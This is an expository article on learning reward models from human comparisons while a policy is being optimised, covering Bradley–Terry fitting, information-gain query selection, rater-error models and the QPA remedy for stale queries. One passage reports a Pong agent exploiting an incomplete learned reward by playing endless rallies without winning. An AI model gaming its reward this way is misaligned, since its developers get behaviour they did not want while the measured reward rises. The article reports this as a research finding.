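# Keeping Human Preference Queries Informative While a Reward Model Is Being Optimised

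## Learning a reward from comparisons while optimising against it

Preference-based reward learning trains an artificial system from people's comparisons of its behaviour. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to collect more of it. Ordinarily somebody has to write the reward function by hand, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. People can recognise a good result, but it is hard to write a formula that identifies one from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

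Comparisons replace the formula. In each preference query, a person, called the rater, sees two or more samples of behaviour and says which is better or ranks them. A training program uses the answers to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour so as to predict raters' choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the system to score highly on it. The two kinds of training overlap, so new queries keep arriving while the system improves, and how informative they are depends on what the partly trained system produces.

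*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Most later work builds on the version with deep neural networks, which Christiano's team introduced in 2017. Researchers often use "preference-based reinforcement learning" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean the same thing, though Kaufmann and colleagues treat the second term as broader. Their survey lists applications in simulated control, video games, robotics, image generation and the fine-tuning of large language models.

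### One round of the loop

A small navigation task from *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method. An agent starts at (1, 1) on a flat square and should reach a goal at (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving at most one unit along each axis per step. It receives no reward signal indicating where the goal is and has eight comparisons to learn from.

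The round starts with the policy, the system being trained, which maps a situation or prompt to an action or response. The policy moves the agent, aimlessly at first, and the program records the trajectories, which are sequences of positions and moves. A policy's visitation distribution describes how often it reaches each position or, for a language model, how often it produces each response. Behaviour is on-policy if the current version of the policy generated it. A trajectory from three updates ago is no longer on-policy, but many training programs store such trajectories in a replay buffer and keep learning from them.

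Next the program cuts short segments out of the trajectories, five steps long in this task, and pairs them for a rater to compare. With a language model, the pair would be two responses to one prompt. Christiano and colleagues showed their raters film clips lasting one to two seconds. Raters could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't be compared, in which case the program discarded the query. Raters took three to five seconds on average to answer.

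The program adds the answer to a database of all the earlier ones and refits the reward model to the whole database. The policy then trains on the revised reward, which changes the agent's behaviour, and its new trajectories supply the next pairs. In the 2017 system, acting, querying and fitting ran asynchronously. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for such methods, describes a simpler procedure that alternates between training the policy for a while and refitting the reward model.

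The feedback budget, the number of queries that raters will answer, is tiny compared with the amount of behaviour the system generates. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. They answered about 900 queries in under an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and 5,500 for an Atari game. The rate of queries roughly halved each time the number of elapsed time steps doubled. The early queries gave the policy a usable reward to start from, and the later ones were needed because a learning agent gets into situations that the early ones didn't cover.

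### From choices to a reward

A choice between two clips is not a number, so something has to connect the two. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the total that the reward model gives to segment A, summed over its steps. The assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

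P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

Suppose the reward model gives A a total of −4 and B a total of −5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 0.73. Equal totals give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings estimating the chance that one beats the other.

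Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that these predictions agree with the recorded answers. The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all answered queries:

L = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A)]

Here μ(A) is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. If the rater answered "equal", μ(A) and μ(B) are both 0.5. In the example, a choice of A adds −log 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss. A choice of B would add 1.31, and refitting would move the two totals closer together or reverse their order.

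The formula depends only on the difference between the clips' scores, so adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change the prediction for two clips of equal length. This is why the 2017 system rescaled its learned rewards before training on them. The rater judges a whole clip, but the reward model has to divide the credit among the steps, and working out which step deserved it can take many comparisons.

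For language models the formula is the same, with one score for each response given its prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as the standard reward model and calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences. The approximation fails, for example, when the choice is obvious. The formula drives the chance of a wrong answer towards zero as the difference in reward grows, but people still press the wrong button occasionally. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time. This lowers the prediction of 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95, which limits how much a single mistake on an easy pair can affect the fit.

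### Why the loop is circular

The policy determines which behaviours can be compared, the comparisons determine the reward, and the reward determines how the policy changes, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the examples stay fixed while a model fits them. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) formalises this dependence. The policy that is optimal for the reward model's parameters, ν, generates the trajectories from which the comparison pairs are drawn, so ν affects the loss through both the model's predictions and the pairs used to evaluate them. The common procedure accounts only for the predictions, and Chakraborty and colleagues argue that it therefore optimises the wrong objective. A change in ν may improve the fit to the current pairs while moving the policy towards behaviour that no pair has covered. *SAIL* (2024) makes the same argument for language models that continue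 to collect comparisons during training.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that even with unlimited data, the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that generated the comparisons. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences, and the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs are compared most often.

Christiano and colleagues ran an experiment on the video game Pong in which they gathered all the queries at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. This is a case of reward-model overoptimisation, in which the learned reward rises while true quality falls. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has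 to continue alongside training.

### Two ways for a query to fail

Continuing to ask questions is not enough, because the later ones can be poor. After several rounds in the square example, the agent may head up the diagonal and spend most of its time between (6, 6) and (8, 8), where it still needs guidance on the last stretch. The replay buffer also contains the aimless trajectories from the beginning.

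Say the program picks two of the old segments, one that loiters at (1, 1) and one that loiters at (2, 2). The true reward at every step is minus the distance to the goal, so the totals over five steps are about −63.6 and −56.6. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model with these totals picks the segment nearer the goal more than 999 times in 1,000. The answer is correct, but it concerns a corner that the agent has left. Some of it may carry over, since a neural network fitted near the start also gives scores near the goal, but nothing ensures that those scores are accurate. Hu and colleagues named this problem query-policy misalignment, meaning that the queries show behaviour that the current policy rarely produces.

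Suppose the program instead picks two new segments. One runs straight from (6, 6) to (8, 8) in five evenly spaced positions, and the other follows the same path shifted back by 0.01 along each axis. Their totals differ by 0.07, and the formula gives the better one a 52 per cent chance of winning. The two clips look the same to a person, so the query lacks distinguishability, which is how reliably a rater can tell the options apart in quality. A rater who has to choose does so almost at random. An answer of "equal" carries some information, and Christiano and colleagues found ties useful as long as they were not too common, but if most of the query budget went on ties, most of the reward would remain unlearned.

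Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) observe in *PB²* that policies optimised for the current reward model tend to generate similar queries, because training favours whatever scores best and the alternatives disappear. A whole population of candidates can narrow in the same way until its members are hard to tell apart, which is called consensus collapse.

The obvious way to avoid stale queries is to draw both options from the current policy or something close to it, as Hu and colleagues do by restricting the choice to the most recent trajectories. In the example, every pair would then come from the stretch that matters. But as the policy improves, its paths converge along the diagonal, and a growing share of the pairs will look like the two near-copies. Driss and colleagues add that such queries won't include a better route if it runs through a region the agent never enters.

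Queries that compare near-copies can be avoided by choosing options that differ more, which are easiest to find among stored old trajectories. For example, a fresh diagonal segment, with a total of about −21, could be paired with the one in which the agent loiters at (1, 1), with a total of about −64. Raters will choose between these without hesitation, but after a few rounds the reward model will predict their answer. The expected information gain (the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward that an answer will bring) is then close to zero, and half of the query shows behaviour that the policy has abandoned. Two old segments from opposite corners might give the reward model more information about the square as a whole, but both would be entirely off the path the agent now takes.

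Segments can be both varied and current while the policy still acts with a good deal of randomness. The conflict between the two gets worse as optimisation proceeds, because training removes the variety that on-policy queries depend on. With eight queries in total, each wasted one uses up an eighth of the budget.

### Raters and simulated teachers

Much of the research on these failures replaces human raters with a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries using a known true reward. The program answers immediately, and the experimenter can measure how well the final policy does on the true reward. Neither is possible with human raters, and Lee and colleagues call using them prohibitive for anyone who needs to compare many algorithms quickly.

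The simplest simulated teacher adds up the true reward of each segment and picks the larger total. Given the two near-copies above, it always picks the better one, and would do so even if their totals differed by only a ten-thousandth. An experiment that relies on such a perfect teacher therefore hides much of the harm that indistinguishable options do, and may make a method look better than it would with people.

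*B-Pref* offers imperfect teachers, each with one flaw. One chooses at random in the proportions of the Bradley–Terry formula, and another gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. A short-sighted teacher discounts earlier steps by a factor of 0.9 each, so that in a clip of fifty steps the first counts for less than one per cent as much as the last. Another skips queries in which neither segment is any good, and another declares a tie when the totals are close. Driss and colleagues make this last teacher harsher by having it give a random label when two returns lie within a set percentage of each other. At a threshold of 5 per cent, returns of 100 and 104 would be labelled at random. A recorded tie correctly trains the reward model to treat the two segments as about equal, whereas a random label recorded as a preference is wrong half the time.

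A newer kind of labeller is a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), the preferences for a simulated robot arm come from such a model rather than from a person or a program with access to the true reward.

People depart from a known reward in less orderly ways than any of these programs. Christiano and colleagues' contractors sometimes disagreed with one another, and they worked at an uneven pace, which may have concentrated their answers in narrow parts of the task. Short clips of the game Qbert may have confused them. They also applied their own standards. In the driving game Enduro, they tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, which the game's score did not reward. These preferences count as errors by the standard used for simulated teachers, but they made the task easier to learn.

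## How much one comparison can teach

A program that chooses its own queries has to predict how informative the answer to each one will be before asking it. The standard measure is expected information gain. This is the average amount by which an answer narrows the posterior, the probability distribution over possible rewards given the answers so far.

For a query Q with two options, programs usually compute the gain in an equivalent form that needs only predictions of the answer:

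information gain = H(answer | Q) − E[H(answer | Q, R)]

H is Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), in units called nats. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and highest for a fair coin, at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (one bit). E is the average over the posterior on rewards R. Since the gain can't exceed H(answer | Q), one comparison between two options can provide at most ln 2 nats of information.

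### Ignorance and real ties

The term H(answer | Q) is the predictive entropy, which is high when the program can't tell which option the rater will choose. The other term, E[H(answer | Q, R)], is the expected entropy of the answer if the program knew the reward. It is high when the rater's own choice is close to a coin flip. Subtracting it removes the uncertainty that learning the reward could not resolve.

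Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, illustrate the difference with a household robot that reaches for plates. Its user's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the robot asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, the question splits the range in half, so the predicted answer is 50/50, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. A choice between 2 and 8 also splits the range at 5 and gives a 50/50 prediction, but most users would answer it easily.

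Suppose the posterior allows only two rewards, equally probable. Option A is better than B by 3 under the first and worse by 3 under the second. The Bradley–Terry model then gives A a 0.95 chance of being preferred under the first reward and a 0.05 chance under the second. The average is 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 0.69 nats. If the reward were known, the entropy would be 0.19, so the expected information gain from the comparison is 0.50 nats. If each reward instead gives A and B equal scores, the average prediction is still 0.5, but the entropy is 0.69 even when the reward is known, so the gain is zero.

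### Why near-copies teach so little

The calculation below is a derivation from the definitions above, not a result from the cited papers. Write D for the reward difference between the two options, and suppose that under the posterior D has mean zero and a small standard deviation s. For small D the logistic function is nearly a straight line, so the chance of choosing A is about 1/2 + D/4. Near one half, the entropy of a choice is H(1/2 + x) ≈ ln 2 − 2x². Putting x = D/4 gives an entropy of about ln 2 − D²/8 for someone who knows the reward, and averaging over the posterior gives ln 2 − s²/8. The predictive entropy stays at about ln 2, because the positive and negative values of D cancel. The difference between the two terms is the gain:

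information gain ≈ s²/8 nats

With s = 0.5 an answer carries about 0.03 nats, and with s = 0.05 about 0.0003. When the options move ten times closer together, every plausible smooth reward assigns them a difference about ten times smaller, so s also falls by a factor of ten. A tenth of the separation therefore gives a hundredth of the information, and it would take about a hundred such queries to learn what one query teaches at the wider spacing. (The approximation holds only for small s. At s = 3 it would give 1.1 nats, more than an answer can carry.)

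The result depends on the rater. If raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the slope of the line falls by a tenth and the gain falls to 0.81 of s²/8. A perfect simulated teacher raises the gain. Its choice is certain once the reward is fixed, so the expected entropy is zero for any pair that isn't exactly tied, and the answer provides the full 0.69 nats however small s is. This makes near-copies excellent queries for such a teacher, although they are nearly worthless when a person answers.

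If the posterior already favours one option, the same reasoning gives p(1 − p)s²/2, where p is the predicted chance of choosing A. At p = 0.5 this is s²/8, and at p = 0.95 it is about a fifth of that.

### Rules for choosing the next query

Most selection rules draw a pool of candidate pairs, score each one and select the pair with the highest score for the next query. The rules differ in how they score pairs. The table shows four of these rules applied to a posterior with two equally probable rewards.

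| Candidate pair | Reward difference under each reward | Predictive entropy | Disagreement (variance of predicted chance) | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | 0 and 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Near-copies | +0.05 and −0.05 | 0.69 | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Open question | +3 and −3 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Settled question | +3 and +3 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

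**Random choice** needs no score and almost no computation. It wastes some queries on settled questions, but it doesn't systematically favour bad ones, and it is often hard to beat. Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016), in *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, compared it with a rule that picks the pair whose difference in utility has the largest variance. They used nine known utility functions as simulated users and averaged five runs on each. The variance rule did best on six functions, and random choice did best on the other three, all plain weighted sums. Random choice also avoided refitting the model before every question.

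**Predictive entropy** uses one fitted reward model to predict the answer to each candidate and picks the pair closest to 50/50. This requires one prediction per candidate. In the table, the rule gives the exact tie, the near-copies and the open question the same score, because a single model cannot distinguish ignorance from a real tie. As the policy converges and the pool fills with near-copies, more and more of the rule's top-ranked candidates will be worthless.

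**Reward-ensemble disagreement** uses an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Each member predicts the chance that the rater will choose A, and the rule picks the pair for which these predictions vary most. Training N members takes N times the compute of training one. The rule handles near-copies correctly if the program compares predicted chances. If it compares only which option each member would pick, members that predict reward differences of +0.05 and −0.05 count as complete opposites, and near-copies can get the top score. The members can also agree and all be wrong, particularly if they have become alike.

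Lee and colleagues tested several of these rules on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. Choosing queries by either disagreement or predictive entropy led to better walking than choosing them at random. A rule that spread the queries as widely as possible over the recorded behaviour did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

**Volume removal** treats the possible rewards as a region and chooses the query whose answer will eliminate the most of it. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) scores each query by its worst case, the smaller of the two volumes that the possible answers would remove, and chooses the query with the highest score. In practice, the program samples rewards from the posterior, predicts the answer under each and averages the predictions. With two options, the score then depends only on how close the average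 is to 50/50, so volume removal ranks pairs exactly as predictive entropy does when both use the same average.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the rater identical options achieves the best possible score under volume removal. They argue that the method still works in practice because the search for a query usually stops at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the global one.

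The search is also slow. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) points out that each query requires solving an optimisation problem and then drawing new samples from the posterior, while the rater waits. Choosing a batch of queries at once removes most of the waiting. But the program then chooses later queries in the batch without the answers to the earlier ones, so it has to avoid redundant queries.

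**Information gain** uses the same samples as volume removal. For each candidate query, the program computes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. This takes computation of the same order as volume removal, but identical options get the lowest possible score, whereas volume removal gives them the highest. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general, so programs choose greedily, one query at a time. Bıyık and colleagues give a guarantee for this shortcut, assuming a finite set of queries and negligible sampling errors. By their formula, a greedy sequence about three times as long as the best one is at least 95 per cent as informative.

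They also assign each query a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and derive a rule that stops the questioning when no remaining query has an expected gain above its cost. For the near-copies in the table, this rule would stop the questioning at almost any realistic price for a rater's time.

Some evidence from people favours information gain over volume removal. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules with simulated users in four environments and with people in three, one of which used a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. Information gain led to significantly faster learning. Volume removal led to more wrong answers, but that count probably comes from the simulated users, because counting wrong answers requires a known reward. In *Asking Easy Questions*, users also reported that the questions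 chosen by information gain were easier.

The computed information gain depends on the quality of the posterior samples. If every sampled reward is wrong about a pair in the same way, the computed gain is close to zero and the program never selects that pair. The rule also counts all information about the reward equally, including information about behaviour that the policy has abandoned or that is too poor to matter.

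**Fisher-information design** measures how sharply the chance p of an answer responds to small changes in the reward's parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and Δ is the vector of feature differences between the two options, one comparison contributes the matrix p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ. F is the sum of these contributions. The D-optimal version picks the query that most increases the determinant of F, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true parameters probably lie. A new query multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)ΔᵀF⁻¹Δ.

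If F⁻¹ approximates the covariance of the posterior, then ΔᵀF⁻¹Δ is the variance s² of the reward difference. For small s, half the logarithm of the multiplier is then p(1 − p)s²/2, which matches the information gain calculated earlier. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, find the same two factors in a neural network, where the effect of an answer is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference between the options' reward gradients. Near-copies have the largest possible p(1 − p), 0.25, but almost no difference in gradient. Predictive entropy depends only on p, so it doesn't account for the small gradient difference that makes near-copies uninformative.

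With k parameters, F has k² entries and inverting it takes on the order of k³ operations. This is easy for a few hundred features and impossible for a large network unless the program reduces the number of parameters, for instance by using only the last layer. The score also relies on a single best estimate of the reward, which may be poor early on. Because the score has no upper limit, the rule can favour pairs that are needlessly extreme. At s = 30 and p = 0.5, it assigns one answer 2.7 nats, about four times the most information a two-way choice can provide.

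### Estimating uncertainty in a neural reward model

Disagreement, volume removal and information gain all need a sample of plausible rewards. When the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, standard sampling methods can produce one. A neural network has too many parameters for these methods, so the usual substitute is an ensemble, such as the three networks Lee and colleagues used. Another is dropout, in which the program switches off a random subset of one network's units for each prediction and treats the varying results as samples.

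Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF is a recent alternative. It adapts the extended Kalman filter, a technique from navigation and robotics that estimates a hidden quantity and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after each noisy measurement. Here the hidden quantity is the set of network parameters, and each measurement is a rater's answer. Zhou and Biyik's networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and so more than 4,000 parameters, which would need an uncertainty matrix of at least 16 million entries. They reduce the matrix to 40,000 entries by letting the parameters vary in only 200 directions.

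To find the directions, the program trains the network for 420 steps on eight labelled comparisons. It discards the first 20 snapshots of the parameters, keeps every other one of the rest, and extracts the main directions in which these 200 snapshots differ. It represents its uncertainty along those directions as a Gaussian distribution. To choose a query, it draws 100 sets of parameters from the distribution and uses them to compute the information gain of each candidate. After the answer, it updates the distribution using only that answer, whereas an ensemble has to retrain on the whole database each time.

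Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 sets of recorded behaviour, covering simulated walking robots, a robotic hand and maze navigation. Each run allowed 60 queries from a pool of 150,000, and a simulated teacher answered them, with roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the labels wrong. A run with PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, about a fifth of the time an ensemble of five networks took. Two statistical methods, both more elaborate, took 355 and 780 minutes. The comparison favours PreferenceEKF because the other methods retrained on all the data. When they cut the retraining to equalise the computation, the ensemble failed to fit the preferences at all.

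Accuracy here means how well the reward model predicted unseen answers over the whole course of learning. When both methods chose queries by information gain, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, a statistically significant difference. Choosing queries by information gain instead of at random raised the ensemble's score by 0.12, but raised PreferenceEKF's by only 0.01, an increase that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). PreferenceEKF with random queries therefore scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with queries chosen by information gain. In this experiment, how the program learned from answers affected accuracy more than how it chose queries.

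Part of the ensemble's disadvantage may come from its small size. In a smaller test, increasing the ensemble from 5 members to 100 considerably narrowed the gap between the two methods, but required much more computation. The selection rule also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or predictive entropy, PreferenceEKF performed worse on average than it did with random queries.

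In these experiments, the behaviour in the pool was fixed in advance, so no policy was changing while the program selected queries. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated teacher with crowd workers, none of the five methods they compared predicted the workers' answers well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. They suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a single Gaussian distribution can't represent. They also leave open whether the approach would work for reward models as large as those used with language models.

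### Errors that depend on the pair

A selection rule needs an assumption about when raters make mistakes, which affects which queries look informative. If a teacher answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time regardless of the query, as one of the *B-Pref* teachers does, a query can provide at most 0.37 nats instead of 0.69. This reduces the information from every query but doesn't penalise near-copies in particular.

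The *B-Pref* teacher that declares ties uses a threshold that grows as the policy improves. The threshold is the policy's average return, multiplied by the segment's share of the episode and by 0.1. For a policy with an average return of 600 over 1,000 steps, two 50-step segments count as equal if their total rewards differ by less than 3. When the average return reaches 900, the threshold is 4.5. Segments from a better policy therefore have to differ by more before the teacher will state a preference, even though they are probably becoming more alike.

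Driss and colleagues' harsher teacher answers at random instead of declaring a tie. If all plausible rewards place a pair inside the teacher's threshold, a random answer carries no information, and neither does a declared tie, because the program could have predicted it. If some plausible rewards imply a clear difference between the options, a declared tie rules those rewards out, whereas a random answer gives only weak evidence against them and may point in the wrong direction.

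This may explain a surprising result from Lee and colleagues. On Quadruped, with 2,000 queries and the teacher that declares ties, the uncertainty-based rules received more ties than the others and still produced the best walking. When the ensemble disagreed about a pair, a tie would have corrected some of its members. Wrong labels were much more damaging than ties. The two learning algorithms they tested did fairly well with teachers that answered correctly, declared ties or skipped queries, but often did badly with teachers that made mistakes. Training the reward model to expect some errors helped only marginally.

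*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) instead simulates raters whose chance of labelling a pair correctly is 50 per cent when the two responses have equal reward and rises smoothly as the gap widens. The paper takes this pattern from psychological models of how people compare things. Under this assumption, responses further apart in reward are always easier to compare.

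Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, disagree. They argue that people also become unreliable when two options are so dissimilar that there is no common ground for comparing them. Their method, Info-Synth, represents the user's ideal as a point in a space of items, and the user prefers whichever item is nearer. The noise in the user's judgement of an item grows with that item's squared distance from the ideal. If a and b are the squared distances to items A and B, the chance of choosing A is a logistic function of

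(b − a) / (σ₀ √(a² + b²))

where σ₀ sets the level of noise. Suppose the ideal lies 1 unit to the right of the program's current estimate, and the program places the two items at equal distances on either side of the estimate. With σ₀ = 0.3, the user picks the nearer item 71 per cent of the time if each is 0.1 units from the estimate, 97 per cent at 1 unit, and 71 per cent again at 10 units.

However, the formula predicts errors at 10 units because both items are far from what the user wants and the difference between them is small by comparison, not because the items are dissimilar. If one item exactly matched the user's ideal and the other was far from it, the user would be as reliable as the formula allows. The formula therefore supports avoiding pairs of two poor options more than it supports avoiding dissimilar pairs.

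Info-Synth uses this model to construct a query instead of scoring a pool. It centres the pair on the current estimate of the ideal, separates the two items along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain, and searches for the best distance between them. This saves a lot of computation, since even 500 items form almost 125,000 pairs. If the query must use existing items, Info-Synth shortlists pairs that resemble the constructed one and computes the information gain only for those. Nadagouda and colleagues report that, on a dataset of text summaries, this was about as accurate as scoring every pair and much faster. Info-Synth also had the lowest tracking error in all their experiments on tuning the controller of a simulated mobile robot. They present the drop in reliability at both extremes as typical of people, but these experiments don't test that claim.

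Few studies have directly measured how human error varies with the similarity of the options being compared. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want a language model to use what it remembers about them, includes one small relevant test. Participants compared two responses and could call one "slightly better" or "much better". Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Consistency was so low for pairs originally rated "slightly better" that the study used only the "much better" pairs to test its models.

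If judgements were independent and equally reliable, 68 per cent agreement would mean that a person chose their usual favourite about 80 per cent of the time. A comparison answered that reliably carries at most 0.19 nats, so at least three or four would be needed to match one perfectly reliable answer. The sample is small, so this is only a rough figure. The strength ratings record how different the responses seemed to participants, not how much they differed on an independent scale of quality.

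## Queries that miss the behaviour being trained

In early work on control tasks with neural reward models, disagreement, predictive entropy and similar rules for choosing queries often did only slightly better than picking pairs at random, although they took more computation and ought to have done much better. Hu and colleagues trace this observation to two studies. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from preferences and demonstrations. In 2021, Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced PEBBLE, which became a common starting point for training simulated robots from preferences. There were exceptions, such as the Quadruped results of Lee and colleagues.

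One possible explanation was the age of the behaviour shown in the queries. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent had gone wrong when all its queries came from the start of training. Neither random selection nor the usual uncertainty rules took the behaviour's age into account.

### Where the chosen segments lay

PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that keeps learning from the old trajectories in its replay buffer. It therefore needs far less simulator experience than an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from fresh trajectories. But PEBBLE also draws its queries from stored trajectories, some of which came from much earlier versions of the policy.

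Hu and colleagues examined how this affects the choice of segments by training PEBBLE on their navigation task with three selection rules. One picked stored segments at random, one picked the pair on which a reward ensemble disagreed most, and one picked only segments the agent had recently produced. Each feedback session had one pair, and the first pair was random under all three rules.

One experiment tracked the policy's visitation distribution during training and plotted the second to fifth queried pairs of segments over it. Segments chosen at random or by disagreement typically lay outside the area the agent was visiting. Choosing by disagreement does not prevent this, because an ensemble of reward models can disagree strongly about places the agent will never return to. Segments drawn from the agent's recent behaviour lay inside the area, and the agent that learned from them performed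 much better.

The reward model learned from recent segments penalised detours more strictly than the true reward did, and Hu and colleagues argue that this made it more useful to the agent at that stage. In a few longer experiments on simulated robots, with feedback continuing throughout training, their method often learned faster than SAC did with the true reward, and on one task, Quadruped run, it also reached higher scores. They suggest that the learned reward captures some of an action's longer-term consequences, which the agent would have to work out for itself from a step-by-step reward.

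A toy task with eight queries is only an illustration, so they also checked three simulated walking and running tasks. At each feedback session, they calculated the probability of the queried segments under the current policy, which was low for PEBBLE. Restricting the queries to recent behaviour necessarily raised this probability, but it also improved the policy's performance considerably with no other change to the method. From this they conclude that query-policy misalignment is "the key factor" in PEBBLE's inefficient use of feedback.

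Misalignment between queries and the policy can't fully explain why random queries do well. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments with PreferenceEKF, random queries did almost as well as informative ones, although the pool of behaviour was fixed and there was no policy for the queries to be misaligned with. Misalignment explains why an informative query may fail to help the policy, but it doesn't explain why the reward model sometimes learns little more from informative queries than from random ones.

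### Query-Policy Alignment

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), picks random pairs of segments from the most recent trajectories that training has already produced. This avoids the extra simulator time needed for the strictest approach, which would run the current policy before each session and compare only the resulting trajectories. QPA doesn't measure disagreement between reward models, so it needs only one. It takes about 20 lines of code on top of the *B-Pref* software.

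On most tasks, QPA draws its queries from the last 10 trajectories, while PEBBLE is set to draw from the last 100. An episode in these walking and running tasks normally lasts 1,000 steps, so QPA's queries come from the last 10,000 steps and PEBBLE's from the last 100,000. On Walker walk, raters answer 10 queries every 20,000 steps, so a budget of 100 queries lasts roughly 200,000 steps, and PEBBLE's queries can reach back about half that period.

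QPA also changes which data the policy learns from. SAC maintains a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates. It normally updates these estimates using steps drawn at random from the entire replay buffer. Most of those steps come from old behaviour, where a reward model trained on recent queries may be inaccurate. In QPA's hybrid experience replay, half of each batch comes from the recent trajectories and half from the entire buffer. Once the feedback budget runs out, QPA returns to ordinary replay.

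QPA's third component is unrelated to recency. It cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips, each 35 to 45 steps long, from every labelled pair of 50-step segments. These clips keep the original pair's label and give the reward model extra training data.

Hu and colleagues added these components to PEBBLE one at a time. Recent queries helped on their own, but the full gain also required hybrid replay. Cutting up the clips helped in most cases. Hybrid replay alone slightly improved performance on some tasks, so part of QPA's advantage comes from how it trains the policy rather than from better queries. Taking 80 per cent of each batch from recent trajectories worked about as well as taking half, while taking none made performance worse.

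Hu and colleagues also varied the number of trajectories available for queries. With 50, performance on Quadruped run didn't improve, probably because many of the trajectories came from policies unlike the current one. Reducing the number from 10 to 5 didn't always help either. They suggest that segments from such a small buffer are likely to resemble each other, which makes the queries less informative. The best buffer size therefore depends on how quickly the policy changes and how varied its behaviour is.

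### What the error bound assumes

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues give a bound to explain why it can be enough for the reward model to be accurate where the current policy goes. Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one. Q is the true Q-function of the current policy under r, Q′ is its exact Q-function under r̂, and Q̂ is the estimate of Q′ that training has produced. E is an average over the states and actions in the policy's visitation distribution. The bound then reads:

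if E|r̂ − r| ≤ ε and E|Q̂ − Q′| ≤ α, then E|Q̂ − Q| ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

The discount factor γ sets how much less each later step counts. Recent queries are meant to reduce ε, the reward error, and hybrid replay is meant to reduce α, the error in estimating the Q-function. Errors in places the policy never visits don't appear.

The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, the value in these experiments, an average reward error of 0.1 per step allows an error of 10 in the estimated Q-values. The proof in the appendix also relies on the unstated assumption that the visitation distribution stays the same when every state in it moves forward by one step. This holds for the long-run behaviour of a policy that never stops, but not for an agent that starts each episode at (1, 1) and heads for a goal. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an aid to intuition and don't claim it is tight.

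A more important limitation is that the bound applies to the value of the policy's current behaviour. Improving the policy requires knowing whether other actions would be better, and the average gives no weight to actions the policy never takes.

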